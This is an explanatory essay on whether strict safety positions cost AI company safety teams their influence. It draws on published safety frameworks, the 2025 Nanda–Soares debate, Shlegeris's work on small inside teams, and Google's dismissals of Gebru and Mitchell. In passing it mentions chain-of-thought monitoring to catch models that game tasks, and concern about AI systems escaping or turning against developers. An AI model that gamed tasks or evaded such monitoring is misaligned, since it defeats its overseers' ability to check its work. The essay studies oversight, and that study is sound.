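# Do uncompromising safety standards cost AI safety teams their influence?

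## What safety teams can decide, and how they lose influence

An AI company's safety team works to find and reduce the harm that the company's systems may do. Some of these teams are called "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" and look for problems such as unfair treatment of some users. Others test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. Nearly all depend on colleagues with other goals, chiefly shipping products, so they must decide how hard to press for safety. One view is that colleagues soon learn to ignore or bypass a team that refuses to compromise, and the company may eventually dissolve it. The opposing view is that a team that keeps compromising ends up defending standards that no longer protect anyone. Researchers argued over this in 2025, and a series of dismissals and resignations between 2020 and late 2026 has given both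 sides examples.

### Advice and sign-off

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who dealt with AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees measured harms, audited systems, attacked products on purpose to find weaknesses ("red teaming") and advised product teams on fixes. Their teams sat inside product or engineering divisions but generally owned no product, so a product manager decided what to ship and when. They were fairly free to measure problems, because measuring didn't delay a release. A fix could mean dropping a feature or missing a deadline, and in those cases the product team could refuse. One applied scientist joined a high-priority launch three months before release and summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines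 and a formal release procedure.

A release procedure can include a safety review without giving the reviewers sign-off power, the formal authority to block or delay a launch. Reviewers without that power can write the assessment, attend the meeting and object, but the launch still goes ahead if the decision maker disagrees with them.

The leading AI developers have written their version of this division into safety frameworks, published policies that tie a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each covered model and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee,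 then decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and it may act without the group, which therefore cannot "filibuster" a decision. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, and OpenAI says the board's Safety and Security Committee receives briefings on the safety evaluations of major releases. The arrangement was still current in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

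The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to sign-off power. Staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, are told afterwards, but both must approve in advance if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' systems already pose. The officer has real authority on paper, but the experts who write the report do not, and the published procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

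Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of artificial general intelligence, makes recommendations and works with a separate internal review group (Google DeepMind, 2025). General release also requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the company's framework. That body can block a release, but its members need not belong to the safety team.

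Some safety specialists don't want a veto. Many of those Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their main contribution as providing good information, and some thought product managers were the right people to weigh it against cost and usefulness.

### What "uncompromising" can mean

People who call a safety team uncompromising may mean any of four things. The team may hold a high standard, asking for more testing or stronger safeguards than the company would choose. It may refuse to lower that standard, whatever the company offers in return. Its members may be confrontational. Or they may be willing to take their concerns to reporters, regulators or the public.

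A strict position is a standard that a team will not lower in exchange for other gains, however politely or bluntly the team states it. The standard can be modest. An engineer who courteously insisted for years that no model ship before the agreed tests finish would be taking a strict position. Accommodation means accepting less than the team thinks is needed in order to keep goodwill or win something else. Some of the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* did this when they wanted a higher standard than the bare minimum their product colleagues would ship, but agreed to spread the fixes over several releases.

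Taking safety concerns outside the company is also separate from refusing to compromise within it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, but the fact that people spoke to a reporter doesn't show what they had asked for at work or whether they would have settled for less. A company that punishes someone for a leak or a rude email is therefore not necessarily punishing them for their safety standards.

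### Four signs of influence

Influence is the effect a team has on what the company does. It shows in the decisions the team changes, the resources it receives, its access to decision makers and their plans, and whether it survives. These often don't rise and fall together.

A safety team can keep its place in a company without changing what the company does. One group got a fairness measure built into the platform its company uses to compare versions of a product, so the result became available in ordinary testing. A member of that team told Ahlawat and colleagues that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Similarly, OpenAI's advisory group reviews a report on every covered model, but nothing in the rules prevents the chief executive from overruling it every time. Some of the work can also continue after the person doing it has gone. Another of Ahlawat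 and colleagues' interviewees said that after a senior ethics employee was laid off, the company informally asked the interviewee to carry on some of that employee's work as a volunteer.

Changed decisions are the sign of influence that matters most to people outside the company, but they are also the hardest to trace back to a safety team. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (November 30, 2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that treats a developer's willingness to hold back a model as one of the factors that determine the size of the risk. The company did change a decision, but the announcement alone doesn't show whether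 the change came from a safety team's advice, Amodei's own conviction or outside pressure. Mills's article had appeared six days earlier, but the dates are no evidence that one event caused the other.

### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for this predicament in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who think their organization is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or object and try to repair it from inside, which he called voice. An objection carries more weight when management fears that the objector may leave. But a critic who leaves can no longer object from inside, and the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work.

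Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. He discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and felt no obligation to act on them.

A company can make it easier or harder for employees to voice concerns. Anthropic promises that staff can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, that they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that the company will protect them from retaliation. Rules it published in March 2026 also let employees ask informally about a possible violation (Anthropic, 2026). The scaling policy rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns, so a person can combine Hirschman's two responses by leaving and then objecting in public. But the reporting channel is for breaches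 of the policy, and an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report.

### The two arguments

The argument against strict positions runs as follows.

1. Most safety teams advise, and the people they advise can go ahead without them.
2. Those people consult advisers who help them reach their goals, and they avoid or remove advisers who keep getting in the way.
3. A team that never lowers its standard gets in the way often, and it can seldom point to the benefit, because a harm that did not happen leaves little trace.
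4. A team that nobody consults prevents nothing, while one that gives way on some points and stays can still prevent some harm. Over the years accommodation therefore does more good.

The argument against accommodation starts from the same weak position and goes the other way.

1. Each concession becomes the starting point of the next negotiation.
2. The steps are small, so no single one seems worth a fight, and when no disaster follows, people come to regard the lower standard as normal.
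3. Decision makers who have watched a team give way expect it to do so again, and they discount its objections.
4. Access is valuable only for the harm it prevents. A team that has conceded enough keeps its seat and has nothing left to defend from it.

In the first two of these steps, people gradually lower the standard for what is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called the psychological and organizational side of this the "normalization of deviance," in which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster followed.

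Sign-off power would fundamentally change the first argument, because leaders could no longer proceed without the safety team's approval, although they could still replace whoever held that power. When a team only advises, the dispute is about how conceding on one launch affects later ones. A concession may preserve goodwill that helps the team get a safeguard on the next launch, or it may only teach the product team that it can discount the next objection.

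People can read the same retreat from a published commitment differently, as safety experts did when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that it might now release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That looks like erosion driven by competition, though OpenAI did attach conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

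Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite drew similarly mixed reactions, sometimes from the same people. The company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought this made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. If they are right, some apparent erosion of standards only removes commitments that the company would not have kept. However, a company can describe almost any standard as unrealistic after abandoning it.

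### Why the cases are hard to read

When a safety team persuades a product manager to hold back a feature, the decision usually goes unreported. Even insiders may not know about it. Many of the interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Dismissals, by contrast, make news. Suppose that ten teams take strict positions, seven quietly get what they asked for, and employers publicly dissolve the other three. An outsider relying on press reports will find only those three cases and conclude that strictness always fails. Failures of accommodation also go unreported, because a team that concedes until it has no effect gives reporters nothing to write about. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how much influence teams lose by being strict, relative to how much they lose by giving way.

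The parties also disagree about what happened. When Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020, the company said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. Employers have legal and reputational reasons to prefer one account, departing staff have their own reasons to prefer another, and a non-disparagement agreement may silence one side. So documents written before a departure deserve more trust than statements made after it.

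Companies sometimes close safety teams for reasons unrelated to the teams' stance. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews between February and July 2023, and several participants lost their jobs either before the study began or after their interviews. Staff said companies regard ethics work as optional when money is short, and one said it "really can be wiped out overnight". A new owner may close a team without reading any of its advice. A comparison with more accommodating teams that faced the same cuts would help show whether a team's stance mattered, but outsiders can rarely make one.

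Losing influence can also make a safety team confrontational. A team whose memos go unanswered may argue more forcefully, or turn to the press, because the ordinary routes have already failed. The dispute then looks like the cause of a loss of influence that came before it.

Five questions help to keep these possibilities apart in any particular case:

1. What did the team demand? A named safeguard or a delay of known length is easier to follow through to a result than a general call for caution.
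2. In what form did it make the demand? A memo, a refusal to approve, a threat to resign and a newspaper interview invite different responses.
3. What formal power did it hold, and which allies did it have? An executive's backing can carry a demand that the team could not have enforced alone.
4. What followed, both for the decision and for the team? A company can dissolve a team and still adopt its proposal.
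5. What else could explain the outcome? Budget cuts and new owners are obvious candidates, but so are personal conflicts, a breach of confidentiality rules, and pressure from regulators or competitors that would have moved the company anyway.

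## The 2025 dispute over staying a trusted adviser

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. In September 2025, he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, how safety staff get a large company to adopt their proposals. The same month, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, urged worried staff at AI companies to call publicly for a ban on the most dangerous AI development. Nanda replied to their post that doing so would reduce his influence at work. The argument that followed was about how valuable that influence was and what he was giving up to keep it.

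### How Nanda thinks safety staff gain influence

Nanda used to think of a company as something like an efficient market, where somebody would already be adding any safety measure that helped the business and somebody would block any that didn't. On that view, a safety team could change very little. He now thinks this is badly wrong. In a company of more than a thousand people, many busy managers share the decisions, and nobody has the job of looking for safety measures that everyone else has missed. Machine-learning engineers also tend to fix current problems and put off those expected next year. As a result, many safety measures that nobody objects to won't be built soon unless the safety team builds them.

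The team still has to get the measure into the product. Nanda listed four things that the people who decide care about: whether it solves a problem they recognize, how it affects the model's performance, what it costs to run, and how much work it takes to install. He said academic researchers often forget about side effects. A monitor that spots users planning a cybercrime is useless to a product team if it also flags ordinary requests. Installation can be a bigger obstacle than running costs. A small mathematical change inside a model may need almost no extra computing power, but it alters code that many other teams depend on, so they resist it. A separate program that only reads the model's output bothers far fewer people.

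He therefore looks for techniques that colleagues want today for their own reasons and that will matter more later. One is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Companies have a commercial reason to want this because it can catch a model that games a task instead of doing it. Stricter controls on more dangerous models could later use the same monitoring. By then the safety team has allies, data and working infrastructure, and is asking only for an addition. It also helps to bring finished code, which a manager can accept more easily than a request to lend a busy engineer to a project the safety team promises is a good idea.

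For larger decisions, Nanda recommended becoming a neutral technical adviser whom decision makers trust for knowing the subject and not being ideological. He thinks the safety community has sometimes hyped dangers because it believed nobody would listen otherwise. He wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering, so that people listen when the team is actually worried. His example of a trusted adviser was his manager, Rohin Shah, whom he credits with moving DeepMind in safer directions, largely through this role. A few senior safety staff deal with the rest of the company, and the others supply them with evidence and tools. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, relayed a doubt from the researcher Beth Barnes that technical people join AI companies hoping to steer them but lack the time and skill for internal politics. Nanda saw some truth in this and thought empowering the few who have the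 skill was a partial answer.

Besides goodwill, Nanda points to the role of crises. Organizations often change policy only in a crisis, but a fix that engineers rush out because a problem is blocking a launch tends to be shallow. He likes safety frameworks because they create "managed crises" ahead of time. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Google had already said it would have safeguards in place at a set threshold, so the warning created energy and interest in building them before the danger arrived.

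A threshold of this kind is a strict position that the company has accepted in advance, so the safety team can insist on it without seeming confrontational. This works only if the company doesn't rewrite the threshold when it becomes inconvenient, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both since done with parts of theirs. In Nanda's clearest example of a company responding to a warning, a written commitment therefore mattered at least as much as anyone's reputation for neutrality.

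### The call for a public stance

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Samuel Buteau (who posts as "Ishual") and Bagiński addressed people who join AI companies to make them safer but think the race to build ever more powerful AI is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. They wrote that such people, if they would prefer a ban to the present course, should say so publicly and in words outsiders can understand. They urged staff with some influence to press their employers to allow such statements without retaliation, and to tell the public if they fail. They also wrote that everyone else in the community should praise people who join a company and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

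Part of their case was that many people may want the race to stop, but few will act until they know that others want it too, and private conversations can't establish that. They pointed out that the United States did not cut its nuclear arsenal alone, but Americans did make clear that they supported something better than an arms race. An AI researcher could likewise keep trying to win the race while saying that everyone, including their own employer, should stop. Buteau thought this was more loyal to the employer than nagging it to take on voluntary burdens that its rivals would escape. A friend at one of the companies told him that the logic was fine but that colleagues would react badly anyway.

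They also feared that researchers who stay silent gradually lose sight of why they joined. At each point it seems reasonable to carry on a little longer without making trouble, and the original plan to change the company shrinks into the thought that a worse person would take the job. Buteau and Bagiński valued speaking out partly because it requires a sacrifice. Without that, outsiders can't tell a researcher who is there to reduce the danger from one who wants an interesting, well-paid job and a respectable excuse for it.

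Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* had earlier taken a harder line, arguing that the presence of safety researchers helps the companies recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at one of these companies can be the best career step for some of its readers, so it was a sympathetic host for Nanda.

### What speaking out would cost

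Nanda didn't accept that a ban was the best plan. He thought it was politically infeasible and likely to work badly even if some powerful people supported it. He also said he wouldn't make the statement even if he agreed with it, because either nobody would notice or people inside the company would be annoyed at the trouble it might cause.

Nanda did not expect anyone to be fired, because firing someone would risk creating a martyr. He worried that senior figures would start to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them on decisions they might have influenced. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, because the leaders of other companies had watched several waves of safety staff leave OpenAI. Interviews were especially difficult because a company lets its staff talk to journalists on the trust that they won't produce damaging headlines,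 and someone who breaks that trust will probably stop getting permission. Nanda suggested writing an internal memo instead, or arguing the case loudly in company-wide channels. He objected mostly to the audience, so a researcher could follow his advice and still refuse to lower a very high standard.

Nate Soares, co-author of a book that calls for a global halt, replied that silence misleads policymakers, who are unsure whether the danger is real and look to the people closest to the work for guidance. Employees who say only that AI carries risks, he argued, leave out what would matter to policymakers, which is that they wish somebody would stop everyone, themselves included. Soares had heard from several elected officials who noticed the omission. Nanda doubted that a few more voices would help when famous scientists had already spoken and the heads of the companies had not. He wrote that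 he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees out of thousands made such a statement. Soares thought that even twelve respected people within one company could make the opinion respectable there.

Nanda conceded that the public can draw false conclusions from what lab employees leave out. He said his own 80,000 Hours interview might mislead a listener who assumed he was fully speaking his mind. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting. He added that communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. The interview is therefore good evidence of the methods he recommends, but much weaker evidence of how often they fail.

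Soares then imagined a researcher who remarks in passing, at the end of a friendly podcast, that it would be better if the world stopped. If the company responds by no longer letting the researcher give interviews, Soares argued, the researcher should doubt that it offers much influence over anything important, and would probably do better elsewhere. Nanda thought this inferred too much from a press policy, because the staff who approve interviews are there to avoid bad headlines, and different people decide which safety techniques go into a model. Soares agreed that large companies are incoherent in this way, but argued that the researcher should therefore treat a first warning as a chance to explain the issue and make senior people decide. Their answer would at least be informative, although a bad one would hurt the researcher and, in Nanda's view, might also hurt the rest of the safety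 team.

Other commenters disagreed about how large that downside is. One, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, had once shared Nanda's view but later dropped it. While at OpenAI, this person had been vaguely afraid to speak publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. Another commenter had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause but now thought it premature, because early demands can look like crying wolf and use up political will that a later pause would need.

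An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable gave the most direct evidence from inside a company. The employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a global moratorium lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement. They regularly voiced such views inside Anthropic and said they had not suffered much socially for it, but wouldn't expect the same at other companies. This is one person's report, and employees who have suffered for speaking up may be less inclined to post about it. Colleagues may also tolerate views about what the whole world should do more easily than a refusal to approve their upcoming launch.

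By the following summer, far more than 50 employees had signed a joint statement. It asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The list of signatories had 1,134 entries, including Nanda, Shah and Amodei, when akrolsmir copied it on July 28 (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). But the statement asked for much less than a ban, and signing it wasn't dissent. In an endorsement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic pointed to the signatures of its chief executive and several co-founders. Even so, 267 of the signatories on the July 28 list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have had various reasons, but some probably still saw a risk in being named.

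A case closer to what Buteau and Bagiński wanted came that September, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Punishing the two employees would have been awkward because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. A researcher elsewhere can't safely assume the same protection.

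### Ten people with little political capital

Nanda was describing a company whose decision makers at least consult the safety team. Earlier in the year, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research had asked what staff should do where leaders hardly care. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in a great hurry, where ten employees are really concerned that its AI systems might turn against their developers and everyone else only claims to care. As in many start-ups, the ten can begin projects without much permission, but they have little political capital. All they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

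Their safety measures must therefore use few resources and make almost no work for anyone else, because the company will remove whatever gets in another team's way. Shlegeris sometimes pictured the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The ten can still build something complicated if they run it entirely by themselves. The group must make these accommodations to survive, but Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people might still substantially reduce the risk the company posed. When people considered leaving a company with very few safety staff, he usually advised them to stay.

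Shah, Nanda's example of a trusted adviser, objected in the comments that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder. The best exception he could think of was checking records of the company's own use of AI after the fact, and even that would inconvenience some people. He also thought 3% of computing power was far too generous. Ten people might be 1% of the research staff, and by assumption the company would value their work less than everyone else's, so he guessed 0.3%. Another commenter replied that Shah was generalizing from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Another worry, similar to Nanda's, was that a company might conclude that people concerned about misalignment keep causing problems, and stop hiring them.

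If Shah is right, a team that avoids all friction rules out nearly everything useful, so it needs to know which kinds of friction its colleagues mind most. In another online discussion, a safety researcher at an AI company suggested that colleagues most hate a safety review that delays a release. They mind much less if the safety team takes 5% of the computing power, and less still if it works somewhere out of their way. On this view, the team should take the resources and avoid delaying releases. A critic answered that a company could then use the team as a "safety-coated PR shield", since nothing the team did would slow a release. The researcher replied that both sides can gain from a trade without either getting everything it wants. Such a trade seems right for research and for safeguards that a team can prepare while others build the model. It doesn't help when a model isn't yet safe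 to release, because then the release has to be delayed.

### When there is no fixed safety budget

In a later post, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris examined the model behind this sort of advice. A developer can often make an AI system safer by making it less useful, and the most usefulness it will give up is its safety budget. Safety staff can invent techniques that add more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss. If the budget is fixed, they should choose the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost. Insisting on one measure that greatly reduces usefulness then uses up budget that could have covered several measures that each reduce it only slightly.

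The model fits a developer that shares the safety team's beliefs but is in a rush, perhaps because a dangerous rival is a year behind. It can also fit a developer that cares much less, provided it will accept concessions up to some total burden and let the safety staff choose them. Valuable employees might secure this arrangement by threatening to quit, which is Hirschman's point that being able to leave gives people's objections more weight. The team can then refuse to compromise on the total burden while being quite flexible about which concessions it asks for.

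The model fails when the company is trying to satisfy people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the safety team's. If employees who haven't thought much about a risk are angry about it, the company will choose the cheapest way to calm them, which may do little for safety. Outside assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience. Legislators must pick safeguards in advance, favour those that an inspector can verify, and deal with company lobbyists who try to weaken them. The company isn't looking for the largest reduction in risk per unit of cost in any of these cases, so whatever it saves on one safeguard doesn't become available for a better one. A team that drops a demand to preserve the budget may get nothing in return.

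Shlegeris therefore recommended judging such demands one at a time, by political feasibility. A demand's cost to the company matters, but it may matter less than how easy the demand is to understand, which groups happen to like it and whether anyone can check compliance. An expensive safeguard with a simple rationale and strong support could succeed where a cheaper, more effective one fails because nobody outside the safety team understands it.

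He also worried that years of taking the companies' perspective had biased him towards asking what people with weak influence can do, rather than how to bring about major changes. He still thought that a few insiders using techniques that place little burden on the companies might account for an important share of the reduction in risk. But since *Ten people on the inside*, he had become less attached to that approach and more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He left the full explanation for later. His shift is notable because he had worked out the accommodating strategy in such detail, but it doesn't show that pushing harder works.

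### An illustration with invented numbers

A hypothetical safety team faces four launches, one per round. If it accommodates the company every time, it removes 7 units of risk per round, or 28 in all. It could instead hold out in the first round for a stronger safeguard that would remove 20 units. The company gives in with probability *q*. If the company refuses, the team removes no risk that round.

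In the first round alone, holding out removes 20*q* units on average and accommodating removes 7, so holding out removes more if *q* exceeds 35%.

Now suppose that the company dissolves the team if the stand fails, while success leaves three further rounds worth 7 units each. A successful stand is then worth 20 + 21 = 41 units and a failed one is worth nothing, so the team needs 41*q* to exceed 28. The threat of dissolution therefore raises the confidence the team needs to 28/41, or 68%, which is nearly double the earlier threshold.

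Finally, suppose each concession also halves the next round's gain, because the company treats the lower standard as its new starting point. Accommodating then removes 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 units, or about 13.1. A successful stand is still worth 41 if it prevents this erosion, so the threshold falls to 13.1/41, or 32%.

| Assumptions | Accommodating removes | Holding out removes, on average | Holding out pays if *q* exceeds |
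|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 7 | 20*q* | 35% |
| Four rounds, and failure ends the team | 28 | 41*q* | 68% |
| The same, and each concession halves the next gain | 13.1 | 41*q* | 32% |

The 32% threshold assumes that the victory lasts. If the team wins once and then goes back to conceding, its later rounds bring 7, 3.5 and 1.75 units, and the threshold rises to 41%. The threshold also depends on how likely a failed stand is to end the team. Without erosion, a 50% chance of that puts the threshold at 57%. If failure never ends the team, the threshold is back at 35%, because the team risks only the first round's gain.

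For any given chance of success, then, the dispute depends on how likely dismissal is and how fast standards erode. Nanda expected a team to lose access rather than be dismissed, but a team that nobody consults removes no more risk than one that has been dissolved. Buteau and Bagiński in effect claimed that standards erode quickly, starting with the employee's own intentions. But a team can raise its chance of success. Finished code and a reputation for not exaggerating should make a company more likely to give in, so Nanda's methods could be most valuable to a team that eventually intends to hold out.

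## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2022

On December 1, 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, gave a vice president written conditions for staying at the company. Google refused them in writing, and by the next night she no longer worked there. Because the demand and refusal were written down and her departure followed so quickly, the case comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a strict demand. But her conditions concerned how Google reviewed research papers rather than the safety of a product, and they followed two years of conflict over other matters.

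### A small team with some successes

Margaret Mitchell formed the team in late 2017, and Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru had helped show that commercial systems for detecting gender in photographs were nearly perfect on white men but very inaccurate on Black women. The team had about a dozen members, and both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher at the Google Brain laboratory. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Google presented the team as a model for more than three years.

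The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products. Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that product teams seldom had engineers to spare for safeguards, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself, much as Nanda later recommended. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" for an engineer. A member of the team quietly raised this with an engineer on the project, more conversations followed, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Mitchell's team also created Model Cards, documents that record where an algorithm works well or fails. The team deliberately chose a neutral name for them, and Google's cloud division adopted them.

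The team also helped persuade Google to limit face recognition to a service that identified public figures for vetted media customers. Microsoft and Amazon were selling the technology for almost any use, so Google was giving up revenue. The team could therefore win changes that cost Google money.

Gebru and Mitchell were much less diplomatic about how Google treated its staff. Two months after she arrived, Gebru joined a worldwide employee walkout over the company's treatment of women. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document saying that senior managers dismissed complaints about inequality as "temper tantrums". One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was far outside the norm, and that some people avoided technical topics around her because they feared being pulled into arguments about race and gender. Gebru admitted that speaking up had made her enemies,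 but thought one of the fiercest disputes had done some good.

Both women noticed that colleagues were leaving them out of meetings and email threads. In September 2020 they learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to process and produce language. Two other "responsible AI" teams attended, but nobody had invited theirs, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics. The team was already losing access before the dispute that ended Gebru's job.

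The team still had some influence. In October 2020 Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, gave Gebru a glowing annual review and encouraged her to help other teams make language software consistent with the company's AI principles. When she mentioned a paper she was drafting on the subject, he replied that he would learn from reading it.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

Gebru wrote the paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and five others, including Mitchell and three more members of the Google team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used earlier research, rather than new experiments, to examine whether language models could be too big.

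"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the environmental cost of large language models. It cited an earlier study's estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The paper added that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from the models.

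Their second concern was the training data. Text from the internet overrepresents younger people and those in rich countries, and attempts to clean it can worsen the imbalance. The makers of one large dataset had removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also removed some of what LGBTQ people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues thought developers should budget for documenting their data and collect only as much as that budget would cover.

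Bender and colleagues also argued that a language model has no access to meaning. They called it a "stochastic", or random, parrot because it strings words together according to the probabilities in its training text. But people readily find meaning in fluent text, so they may trust a model's errors or absorb its stereotypes. The paper described a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and colleagues also worried that the race for higher test scores was drawing researchers away from other approaches to language.

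The paper proposed no ban and set no condition on any Google launch. Developers could have followed much of its advice without giving up their plans. For example, it recommended imagining how a project might fail before starting it. Its rule about data was more demanding, because companies that took it seriously could not have kept building their largest models from web text that nobody had examined.

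### The order and the ultimatum

Gebru said she told Google's communications and policy staff about the paper before writing it and sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. She submitted it for internal review on October 7, and it was approved a day later, according to Vice. In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called her into a meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to either retract the paper or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names from it, and gave her until the day after Thanksgiving.

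Kacholia was vague about what was wrong with the paper. She gave Bengio a document listing its flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. Its criticisms were that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and it included a claim that Google had designed its own language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper. In her next email, Kacholia asked only for confirmation that Gebru would withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

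Gebru then offered to compromise on her authorship, but not on the review procedure. She would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had prepared her team.

The same day, she emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. She wrote that managers had no incentive to hire more women and faced "zero accountability". She also described the secret feedback on her paper, asked whether this happened only to people like her, and recommended looking for ways to pressure Google from outside.

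Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

### Resignation or dismissal

Dean told staff that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company accepted her decision to resign. Gebru said Google had fired her over the email and that she had never offered her resignation, VentureBeat reported.

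The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had set conditions and said she would leave at a later date if Google did not meet them. Google could have negotiated or let her work until that date, but it ended her employment immediately and cited her conduct as a reason for not waiting. That is much closer to a dismissal than a resignation, although her ultimatum made it easier for Google to present it as a resignation.

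Dean also defended the decision on the paper, saying that Google required two weeks for such reviews and had received the paper a day before its deadline. He said the paper ignored research showing that newer models used much less energy, as well as recent work on reducing bias. Gebru's supporters used data from earlier reviews to dispute the two-week rule. At a staff meeting the following February, Dean said it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same paper, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Even if Dean was right about the number, reviewers normally ask for a correction when a citation is bad. The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's departure, according to Science for the People's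 *Stochastic Parrots*.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the changes at Google

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support the argument that Google could police itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents that she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19.

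Google said it fired Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her dismissal removed the team's remaining leader, but it is weak evidence on whether strict positions reduce a team's influence, because Google's stated reason had nothing to do with any standard for AI systems.

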